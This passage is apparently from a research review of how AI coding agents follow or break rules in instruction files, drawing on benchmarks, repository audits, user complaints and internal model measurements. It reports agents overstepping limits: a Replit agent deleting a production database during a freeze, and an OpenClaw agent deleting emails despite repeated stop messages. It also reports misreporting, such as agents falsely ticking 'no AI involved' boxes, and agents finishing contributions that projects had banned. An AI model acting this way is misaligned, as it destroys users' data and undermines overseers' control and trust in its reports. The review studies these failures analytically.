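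In about two-thirds of the runs with the rule, the agent left out at least one marker, and the first omission typically came at about the fourth function. After that, it marked 55.0% of functions in those runs. An agent that writes the marker correctly, omits it, and later writes it again has neither misread the rule nor lost it altogether. In the task with the steepest decline, the agent marked 98% of early functions and 14% of late ones in one kind of file, but it kept marking functions in other kinds of file throughout.

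These results count against inferring shallow processing from a high rate of missed rules. There is no familiar rule about tracking markers, so the agent is very unlikely to have mistaken this one for a more common version, yet it left about a third of functions unmarked. In the 112 of 1,150 runs where the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, 28% of functions still lacked the marker, which suggests that it knew the rule but did not apply it.

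The agent may still have misread the rule as covering only new functions, when it also covered functions the agent changed. Compliance was lowest, at 45.1%, in the one task that mainly involved changing existing code, compared with 71.3% in a task of similar size that involved writing new code. McMillan warns that the two tasks differ in many other ways. Scoring new and changed functions separately within the same task would be a better test.

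### The same rule in four wordings

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, reused the marker and varied the wording of the rule. They added the rule as the last line of real context files in 86 programming tasks from ten repositories, and ran each task three times per wording. They counted a session as compliant only if every function the agent wrote or changed had the marker, so the rates below aren't comparable with McMillan's, which count single functions.

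| Wording | Gist of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Put the marker in every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| With a reason | The same, because an audit system uses the marker | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional | If you add or modify a function, put the marker in it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
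| Prohibition | Never add or modify a function without the marker | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions with one wording of the rule and 17.3% with another. The rule's meaning, its position, the text around it and the tasks all stayed the same, so the difference came from something about the sentence itself, not from the strength of the agent's habit or the difficulty of the edit.

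Scoring whole sessions makes these gaps look larger than they would for single functions. If a session involves ten functions and the agent's omissions are independent, Claude Opus 5's drop from 78.0% to 64.2% would correspond to a drop from about 97.5% to 95.7% per function. Sonnet 5's much larger drop would correspond to one from about 97% to 84%.

Tsuchida and colleagues emphasise that the three agents affected by wording all followed the conditional version less often than the direct one. They suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether the condition applies. An older benchmark, *AGENTIF*, allows a direct test of this idea. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) built it from the instructions of 50 real agent applications and found that models followed conditional rules much less often than plain ones. They then took the conditional rules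 that each of four models had broken and deleted the conditions so that the rules always applied. When they ran the models again, over 30% of the failures disappeared.

Judging whether a condition is met is therefore a real difficulty, but many failures persisted when the agent didn't have to do it. Some of the other failures may have disappeared by chance, since a second attempt with slightly different text can succeed for unrelated reasons. This difficulty explains the marker experiment less well. The direct wording, "every function you add or modify", applies under the same condition, so the agent has to make the same judgement with either wording. Conditions also can't explain why Sonnet 5's performance dropped most with the prohibition, or why it did worse when the rule came with a reason.

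Shallow processing may explain the failures to follow the prohibition. A reader has to combine two negatives, "never" and "without", to see that the rule requires an action. People often fail to combine negatives correctly in the sentence about head injuries. But the agent may also have understood the sentence and treated it as a limit on its behaviour, which made it less likely to add something. Claude Opus 5 followed the prohibition in 70.7% of sessions, not significantly less often than the direct wording, so not all agents have this difficulty. Tsuchida and colleagues also used only one sentence for each style, so some other difference between the sentences could be responsible.

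### Rules that contradict the surrounding code

The marker experiments measure whether an agent remembers to add something, whereas the changelog rule governs a choice the agent can't avoid. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested rules about such choices, and agents followed them far more often.

The researchers built 40 small projects in which the context file required one convention but all the existing code used another. In one project, the file told agents to report status messages with "print", a basic command that displays text, but the existing code used a logging system. Agents faced four or five such conflicts in each project. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, some files required one option and others required the opposite, so an agent that ignored the file and followed its own preference would match the file only about half the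 time.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, followed the file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%. If the file went against the agent's habit in half of the choices, and all 71 exceptions were in that half, the agents would still have followed about 80% of the unusual rules. Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs.

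This is the strongest evidence so far against frequent misreading. A line that requires "print" for status messages differs by one word from a line that requires logging, much as "bottom" differs from "top". If agents often mistook such lines for their familiar versions, the result should have been much closer to an even split.

The results also show that an agent can notice a conflict without mentioning it. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies, but in 20 runs it rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those runs. An agent that changes working code to fit a rule has registered that the two differ.

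These results may not generalise far. The projects were small, the sessions were short, and the agents were newer than McMillan's, so the comparison doesn't show that a forced choice raised compliance. Claude Code also followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to represent money and how to handle configuration. It may have had good reasons to depart from the file there, since a mismatch with existing code can cause serious errors in calculations with money.

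### Failing to find a rule and failing to act on it

In the experiments described so far, the rule was always in a file that the agent loads automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* introduced RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark built on rules that agents often have to find for themselves. Many open-source communities now regulate contributions made with AI. Some ban them, and others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or leave a particular step to a human.

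The benchmark contains 106 reported problems from 49 repositories with such rules. An agent received the problem and a copy of the project, and its run ended with a set of changes and a description of the kind that contributors submit for review. The researchers compared four conditions:

- **Unaided.** The agent received the project as it was.
- **Reminder.** The automatically loaded file included one sentence saying that contributions must comply with the repository's AI policy.
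- **Quotation.** That file included the exact rule.
- **Feedback.** After an unaided run that broke the rule, the agent received a message naming the rule and asking it to fix the submission.

The table gives the share of compliant runs. The feedback rows also count runs that had complied unaided.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
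| Refuse to contribute | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose AI use | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run required checks | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
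| | Quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Leave a step to a human | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most cells are based on 25 to 30 runs, but those for leaving a step to a human are based on only 9 or 10. A score of 0 out of 30 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%.

Agents rarely looked for the rules. In unaided runs where the rule was outside the automatically loaded files, they opened the relevant policy file 12 times out of 347, or 3.5%. In 242 of the 248 violations in unaided runs, the agent never opened the policy. Shallow processing of the rule does not explain those 242 violations, because the agent never saw the text.

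Agents still broke the rule when it was in their context, so failure to read it can't explain those violations. When the file they load at the start quoted a ban, three of the four agents never refused to contribute, and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. The feedback message was even harder to miss because it arrived last and dealt only with the violation. After that message, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

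Simple inattention is a poor explanation for this, because the same agents acted on the same kind of message when it named a missing check. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of unaided runs and in 100% of runs after feedback, so it evidently read such messages and could act on them. Resemblance to a usual rule is also a poor explanation, because a message asking an agent to withdraw its work is hard to mistake for anything else.

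*A First Look* proposes that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. This fits the feedback results well but not the quotation condition, where the ban was in the agent's context before it wrote any code, so it had nothing to undo. A broader version, that agents put finishing the task above following the rule, fits both conditions.

The source of each instruction may also matter, since the task came from the user and the ban from the project. An agent could also reason that it was only preparing changes and that the user would decide whether to submit them, but the benchmark counts the prepared contribution as a violation. The agents' written reasons would help show whether they thought this way.

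The results for required checks are more interesting for the shallow-processing hypothesis. Quoting the rule in the loaded file had almost no effect on any agent, but naming it in a later message brought compliance to at least 90%. The agents were able to run the checks and didn't resist doing so, yet when the rule was only in the loaded file, they behaved as if it were absent. This could happen if they skimmed over the line, but also if they registered it and failed to use it while working on the repair. The message may also have worked because it made clear that somebody was checking.

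Disclosure failed for another reason. Quotation helped three of the four agents, but GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as "Claude", the name of a rival company's model. An agent that discloses AI use under the wrong name has understood the rule but got a fact wrong, so paying more attention to the rule wouldn't correct the error. Some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved.

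RepoComplianceBench covers only policies on AI contributions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* points out that the benchmark leaves out the wider development guidance in context files, and measures compliance with that guidance in real commits.

### Rules that fade in long sessions

An agent may understand a rule, follow it for a while and then stop. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this in 4,416 scripted conversations with 12 models. In each one, the model helped investigate a computer fault. At the second turn, it read a policy with eight rules about the form of its replies. The user asked for a detailed report at some point between turn 5 and turn 25, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

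Three rules required the model to include something, and five prohibited something. Gamage argues that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows but keep following requirements. The results for individual rules, available for four models, don't support such a general claim. The table compares reports written at turn 5 with those written at turn 25, and each figure is based on 30 conversations.

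| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
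| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, followed every rule in all of these conversations.

Only compliance with the ban on bullet points fell sharply in more than one model. Mistral Large 3 also began to use code blocks, but compliance with the other prohibitions stayed high. Qwen 3.5 often failed to add the audit tag, even though that rule was a requirement rather than a prohibition. Strength of habit fits this pattern at least as well as the difference between prohibitions and requirements does. Models tend to use bullet points in technical reports, whereas they can write a whole report without needing the word "however".

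The model's earlier replies also make the results harder to interpret. Once a model has begun several replies with "STATUS:", it can continue the pattern without referring to the policy. A reply without bullet points leaves no such visible example, and a single reply with them sets an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from a loss of attention to the original rule. Replacing the model's earlier replies with perfectly compliant ones would separate the two.

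Adding descriptions of 20 irrelevant tools, about 10,000 tokens, lowered compliance with the ban on bullet points from the outset. At turn 5, Mistral's compliance fell from 73% to 50% and Qwen's from 60% to 10%. A model can therefore fail to follow a rule even early in a conversation if its context contains enough other material.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, used a design that better isolates the effect of a long history. They wrote 103 scenarios in which a user sets a task with a safety rule, talks about other things and then asks the agent to resume the task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a file of experimental data but back it up first. After 84 messages on subjects such as Japanese literature and Bauhaus architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. They varied whether the history was short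 or long and whether the final request repeated the safety rule.

The table shows how often five of the agents completed the task while breaking the rule, averaged over five repetitions.

| Agent's model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
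| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

For GPT-5.5, a long history did no harm if the user repeated the rule, and leaving the rule out did no harm if the history was short. Only the combination did. Shen and colleagues express this as a difference between differences in the rate of safe completion (SC):

(SC long, not repeated − SC long, repeated) − (SC short, not repeated − SC short, repeated)

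For GPT-5.5, this was (76.3 − 88.7) − (90.3 − 89.3) = −13.4 percentage points. It was negative for all seven models tested, including two small ones that often failed at the tasks themselves.

The task, the tools and the original rule were the same throughout, so the result rules out several explanations. The agent could make the backup and understand the rule, and it didn't prioritize deletion over safety when the rule was recent. An initial misreading should have caused as many violations after a short history as after a long one.

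It is less clear that the agent forgot the rule. A user who repeats the request after a long break and leaves out the backup may no longer want one. An agent might remember the original condition and conclude that the new request replaced it, though this inference is less natural when the two requests are close together. Shen and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't identify an internal mechanism of forgetting. If the agent's reasoning just before the deletion contained the words "the user no longer needs a backup", forgetting couldn't be the cause.

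### Many rules at once

Real instructions contain many rules, and an agent that follows most of them may still rarely follow them all. The 707 instructions in Qi and colleagues' benchmark averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. OpenAI's o1-mini followed 59.8% of individual rules, the highest share of any model tested, and no model followed every rule in more than 27.2% of the instructions. For instructions of more than 6,000 words, that share was close to zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

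*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later models on 217 coding tasks, with an average of about 33 checks per task. The rules came from system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and other sources, and the researchers made sure the rules didn't contradict one another. Models passed between 79.75% and 85.64% of individual checks, but passed every check in only 9.66% to 28.11% of tasks.

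The second range is low, but higher than expected from the first. An agent that passes each check 85.64% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 33 in less than 1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which had that score, passed all 33 in 28.11% of tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of them. This could be because an agent that overlooks an entire document breaks many rules at once. Some tasks may also be harder or contain overlapping checks.

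A concentration of failures is at least a reason not to treat each broken rule as a separate misreading. The number of rules may also cause failures by itself, as it did in the human experiments on goal neglect. Qi and colleagues found that success declined as instructions became longer and contained more rules, but they compared different instructions, and long ones may also contain harder rules. McMillan kept the rule and the tasks the same and found no effect of length up to 500 lines.

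Neither benchmark provides much evidence about unusual rules in particular. Ding and colleagues didn't run the tasks without the rules, so their pass rates include things agents would have done anyway. Making the rules consistent prevents failures caused by contradictions between them, but a rule can still conflict with an agent's habits or slow down its work.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how closely an unusual rule resembles the usual one. The "@tracked" marker doesn't resemble any familiar rule, and the four wordings Tsuchida and colleagues compared all differ from familiar rules to the same degree. Xu and Wu built projects with rules that reverse a familiar convention, but they didn't include a second wording that expresses the same reversal in an unfamiliar way.

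Their projects would be a good starting point. For each convention that goes against the model's habit, an experimenter could write one version of the rule close to the familiar wording and one far from it, like the "bottom" and "oldest first" versions of the changelog rule. If shallow processing causes the failures, the close wording should produce more of them.

Agents might also follow the distant wording better just because it is clearer. To check this, the experiment needs conventions on which the model has no settled habit, such as whether short helper functions go above or below the code that uses them. The agent could not mistake either wording of such a convention for a familiar one, so any difference between the close and distant wordings would reflect clarity alone. Shallow processing predicts that the close wording will have a larger disadvantage where the model has a strong habit.

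Noisy-channel correction predicts the same result, so in half of the runs the context file could open with a statement that two maintainers had proofread it. The statement makes a writing error seem less likely without pointing to any particular line. An agent that had been correcting supposed errors should then break the closely worded rule less often. If the statement only made the agent more careful in general, it should also reduce failures on unrelated rules in the same file.

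The design would need many pairs of rules, since a single pair could differ in some accidental way, and short sessions, so that fading doesn't obscure the result. An experimenter would need nearly 700 independent runs for each wording to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15% of rules broken. That is feasible, since McMillan ran 1,650 sessions. If agents broke the two kinds of rule equally often, resemblance would explain little of the failure rate, and habit, fading and the pressure to finish would be better explanations to investigate.

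## Records of agents at work

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the rules and set the tasks. Other evidence comes from agents working under rules that people wrote for their own work. It includes the changes agents made in public repositories, users' complaints and a few accidents reported in the news. These records cover many more kinds of rule than any experiment, but nobody controlled the conditions, so it is harder to tell why an agent broke a rule.

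### Checking commits against context files

For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of context files from 268 public repositories. They matched each version with the commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while it was in effect, a total of 6,541 commits.

Checking thousands of different rules required automation. A small language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions and selected 6,552 that were explicit, required a concrete action and would leave a trace in the files if followed. This step removed many rules about process. For example, "Run the linter" clearly tells the agent to use a tool that checks code for common mistakes, but the finished files don't show whether it did.

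For each remaining rule, a second model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the rule and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of at least one other script. This gave them scripts for 4,123 rules, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real commit.

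A rule's compliance rate is the share of applicable commits in which its script found that the agent had followed it. The average rate was 59.8%, but few rules were near it. The rate was 100% for 54.4% of the rules, 0% for 37.3%, and in between for the other 8.3%. A rule that stayed in a file through several versions appears to count once for each version, so the 2,053 rules probably include repeats.

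### How much of the all-or-nothing pattern is real

Part of the pattern comes from the small number of commits per rule. The median rule applied to three commits, and 540 rules (26.3%) applied to just one, so they could only score 0% or 100%.

Small samples can't explain most of this all-or-nothing pattern. If agents had a 60% chance of following a rule in each commit, 28% of rules that applied to three commits would be followed in all or none of them (0.6³ + 0.4³), but only about 9% of rules that applied to five commits would be. Among the 819 rules that applied to at least five commits, the observed share was 86.2%.

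This calculation treats commits as independent, but they often aren't. An agent may make several in one session, so one lapse can affect them all. The scripts also checked each changed file in full, not just the lines the agent changed. If a person had misplaced a changelog entry earlier, every later commit to that file could count as a violation.

Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and judged that 67 (71.3%) correctly checked what the rule required. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If the changelog rule gave "Fix login error" as a sample entry, a faulty script might require those exact words and fail every commit. If scripts for the 2,053 rules were faulty equally often, about 590 would be wrong, compared with 766 rules that agents appeared never to follow. Not every faulty script fails every commit,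 so these faults probably explain only some of the 766. But a script that is too strict tends to give the same wrong result each time, which makes it look as if agents never follow the rule.

Other scripts overstate compliance. When a commit contained nothing relevant, 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported that the agent had complied. Voria and colleagues therefore checked only commits that touched the right type of file, but a change to README.md could still count as a test of the changelog rule, because CHANGELOG.md has the same extension. They couldn't estimate how the two kinds of error together affected the average.

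They also had no record of what the agents would have done without the rules, so some rules that the agents always followed may just describe their default behaviour.

### What a rule that agents never follow suggests

At least some of the pattern is probably real. If agents broke rules through random lapses, most rules with several commits would be followed in some and broken in others. When agents break a rule every time, that suggests a more stable cause. The rule may conflict with a strong habit, or the agent may never take it in.

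Shallow processing could be just as stable. Each new session loads the same text, often into the same model, so a model that mistakes a sentence for a familiar one in one session will probably do so again in the next. The pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish misreading from habit.

An agent can score 0% even if it partly followed the rule. McMillan's agents often put the marker comment in most functions but left it out of some. A script that requires the marker in every function would record those runs as violations, just like runs with no markers at all.

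Voria and colleagues didn't code how unusual each rule was, so their study doesn't show whether the rules that agents never followed were unusual ones. Their categories are a poor substitute, because a rule about testing, for example, can require something the agent does anyway. Agents followed rules about implementation details 63.6% of the time on average and rules about testing 49.2% of the time. This was the only difference between categories that remained significant when the researchers excluded rules with few commits.

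Copilot had an average compliance rate of 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code, but this difference is similarly hard to interpret because their context files contained different mixtures of rules.

### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' reports instead of files. They collected 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding. They used GPT-5.1 to find passages in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect.

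The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. Of these, 863 (13.0%) were instruction violations, in which the agent broke an explicit requirement about how to do the work. The only more common type, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts by hand to check the model. Averaged across the types of failure, about 95% of its labels were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

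The 13.0% is a share of complaints, not the rate at which agents break instructions. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users written examples of different types of failure and asked which they had encountered. The types that more users had experienced were not the ones that appeared more often on Reddit. Recall was also a poor guide to which types users had experienced. Of the 16 participants asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure.

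The share of complaints that were about agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the 18 months. Models may have become better at following instructions, but users may also have started giving agents longer tasks. Longer tasks would produce more complaints of other kinds and lower this share even if agents departed from instructions just as often.

In one of the written examples, a user asks an agent to fix exactly two errors and leave all other files alone. The agent correctly restates these limits and then rewrites large parts of the project. GPT-5.1 wrote the example from a set of real posts, so it illustrates a type of complaint and isn't a record of one event.

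### A failure label that resembles shallow processing

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to label the causes of agents' failures directly, using benchmark runs rather than everyday use. They gave GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. A judge model then classified the 1,995 failures from 3,132 runs.

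One label, "Partially Understand Instruction", is close to shallow processing. It covers runs in which the agent grasps the main action but misses a qualifier or exception introduced by words such as "except" or "only if". In one example, the instruction is to change the permissions on all files except the user's own, but the agent changes them all.

Their results don't show how common this is, because they count it in the same category as instructions that were unclear to begin with, such as a request for "churned users" that doesn't say how long a customer must be inactive to count. That category makes up 25.9% of failures on operating-system tasks. Even this figure is doubtful, because the breakdown by model gives 23.4% for Claude and leaves at most 17.7% for GPT, both below the supposed average.

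The labels also depend on guesses about the cause, because different causes can lead to the same action. In one case, a robot has to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl but puts it in the bowl of the same colour. The error is much like reading "bottom" as "top", because the instruction reverses a more common one. Wang and colleagues list it twice, once as a failure to interpret the word "mismatching" and once as an assumption that the goal was the usual matching version.

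The labelling guide for the short example runs in the paper's appendix counts any violation of an explicit constraint as an "instruction misunderstanding", so the label shows only that the agent broke a constraint. Human judgement doesn't settle the cause either. When two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Two agents that deleted data

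Accidents that became news often come with the user's own account and screenshots. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze".

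Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking the agent, after he discovered the deletion, whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during the freeze. In screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent replied that it had "panicked" and had disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes. Lemkin's question didn't mention that directive, so unless he had supplied it elsewhere in the conversation, the agent could still find its text. This doesn't prove that the text was in the agent's context when it deleted the database.

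The confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the question already contained most of the answer. The agent was also wrong about a documented feature, which makes it hard to rely on its account of its own motives. It claimed that the deletion was irreversible, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Vanlightly reports that Lemkin used it to recover the data.

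Shallow processing is one possible explanation for the deletion. A code freeze is a familiar practice that stops changes to code, but a "code and action freeze" also forbids other actions, such as commands that alter a database. An agent that mistook the instruction for an ordinary code freeze might have treated the deletion as allowed. But it might equally have put finishing its task above the freeze, or misjudged what the command would do.

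The second accident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a computer at home and took orders through a messaging app. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue recalls asking it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and adding "don't action until I tell you to."

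This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation (compaction), and Yue believes the instruction was lost then. If so, the rule was no longer in the agent's context when it deleted the emails, so the agent didn't misread it. Its success with the test inbox also suggests that it could interpret such an instruction correctly. But compaction may not be the cause, because in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, agents sometimes broke a safety rule after a long conversation even though the rule was still in the history.

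Compaction of the original instruction also can't explain why the agent didn't obey Yue's later messages. Within three minutes, Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. These messages are hard to misread. The software may have held them back until the model finished its task, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshots show when Yue sent them, but not when the model received them.

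Yue also raised another possible cause in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She said she had tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files beforehand but might have missed one. Such an instruction would have conflicted with the order to wait.

Afterwards the agent acknowledged breaking the rule and apologised, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. This doesn't show that it knew the rule while deleting emails. By the time it apologised, it could have learned of the rule from Yue's complaints or from a saved copy of the conversation.

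A less damaging incident looks more like shallow processing. Wang and colleagues cite a study of OpenClaw agents in which one refused to "share" emails that contained sensitive data, but sent them when asked to "forward" them. Both requests would have had the same effect, so the agent apparently responded to the word rather than the effect. However, the agent didn't mistake an unusual rule for the usual one.

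### From a record to a cause

Of these records, only the repository study can be used to estimate how often agents break rules in everyday work, because it also counts the times they followed them. Complaints and news stories over-represent damaging failures, especially violations of rules that restrict deletion. A developer who finds a changelog entry in the wrong place will usually move it without reporting the mistake.

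To find out why an agent broke a rule, an investigator would need the exact text in its context when it acted and the reasoning it wrote before acting. An explanation written afterwards can't replace these.

Repositories also make another test possible because they preserve the state of a project before each commit. Researchers could take the rules that agents never followed, discard those with faulty scripts, and run similar tasks from the same starting point. Some runs would include the original rule, some a reworded version, and some no rule, to show what the agent does by default. If agents broke the original rule but followed the reworded one, the wording must have contributed to the failure.

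## Measurements inside models

A record of an agent's work shows what text the agent had and what it did, but not how the model processed that text. With open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can test whether the model registered a rule and whether that information affected the answer. Experiments so far have mostly used short questions and models much smaller than the ones behind current coding agents.

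### How a transformer takes in an instruction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers called its hidden state, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main steps. The attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's hidden state, giving some of them more weight than others. The feed-forward step processes each hidden state separately and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to give every possible next token a probability.

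A transformer can't skip a word the way a reader can. In the instruction "New changelog entries go at the bottom", the word "bottom" goes through as many layers as "changelog". The model can then use "bottom" through attention when processing any later text, including when it writes the edit. In some models, certain layers attend only to recent text, but the other layers can still attend to text further back.

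A transformer therefore processes every word, but its processing could still be shallow. The model might process "bottom" without inferring that new entries belong at the end of this file. It might infer this, but too weakly to override its tendency to write at the top. Or the information might be present in the hidden states, but the steps that choose where to write don't use it.

The first possibility is the closest to shallow processing in people. The last, a known but unused rule, resembles goal neglect, in which people can explain a rule but fail to act on it. A weak signal falls in between, though it arguably fits Sanford and Sturt's definition of shallow processing, in which a word need not contribute its full meaning.

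### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open-weight models leaned towards each answer:

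s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

With natural logarithms, the unit of this score is the nat. If a model gives "walk" a probability of 73% and "drive" 27%, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the model favours walking by 1 nat. Each further nat multiplies the odds by 2.7, so 2 nats means about 7 to 1 and 5 nats about 150 to 1. A negative score favours driving.

Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, by average margins of 2.2 to 13.8 nats. To see which part of the question mattered, the researchers replaced either the distance or the goal. Replacing the distance moved every model towards driving, while replacing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The distance seems to outweigh the goal, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement. Changing "100 metres" to "100 kilometres", for example,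 is a drastic edit, so the researchers treat this comparison as only a rough indication.

The better evidence comes from varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. A model whose answer depended on the car having to be there would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. The preference for walking was just lower for the car wash, by 2.0 to 10.1 nats on average. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by 8.4 nats for coffee and by 4.9 for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

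The goal thus had some effect, but not enough, which fits a weak signal. A simpler explanation is that any mention of a car makes the word "drive" more likely. Repeating the sweep with a trip to buy a gift card at the car wash would help rule this out.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly answered "drive" because its bias towards walking was weak. It favoured walking by only 0.9 nats even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer.

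Models usually have the knowledge they need for such questions. *BrainBench* (2026), where models averaged 40% on similar questions, attributes the errors to a failure to activate that knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues gave 12 models 1,145 tasks that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but carried on with the task in 44.0% of cases, and recognised it and refused in 27.1%. The researchers had selected tasks that made a model fail, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they show that a model can recognise a problem without acting on it.

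### Four versions of one question

A model that says "drive" may have realised that the car has to be there, or it may say "drive" whenever a question involves a car. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, separated the two by preparing four versions of each of 100 everyday scenarios. For the car wash, the versions could look like this:

| Version | Example | Correct answer |
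|---|---|---|
| Active | I want to have my car washed. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Drive |
| Removed | I want to buy a gift card at the car wash. It is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk |
| Explicit | The active version, plus "The car has to be at the car wash." | Drive |
| Control | The active version, plus "The car wash has a blue sign." | Drive |

The control version shows whether an extra sentence helps regardless of its content. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 14 models tested.

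| Model | Active | Removed | Explicit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2% | 76.5% | 94.4% | 69.4% |
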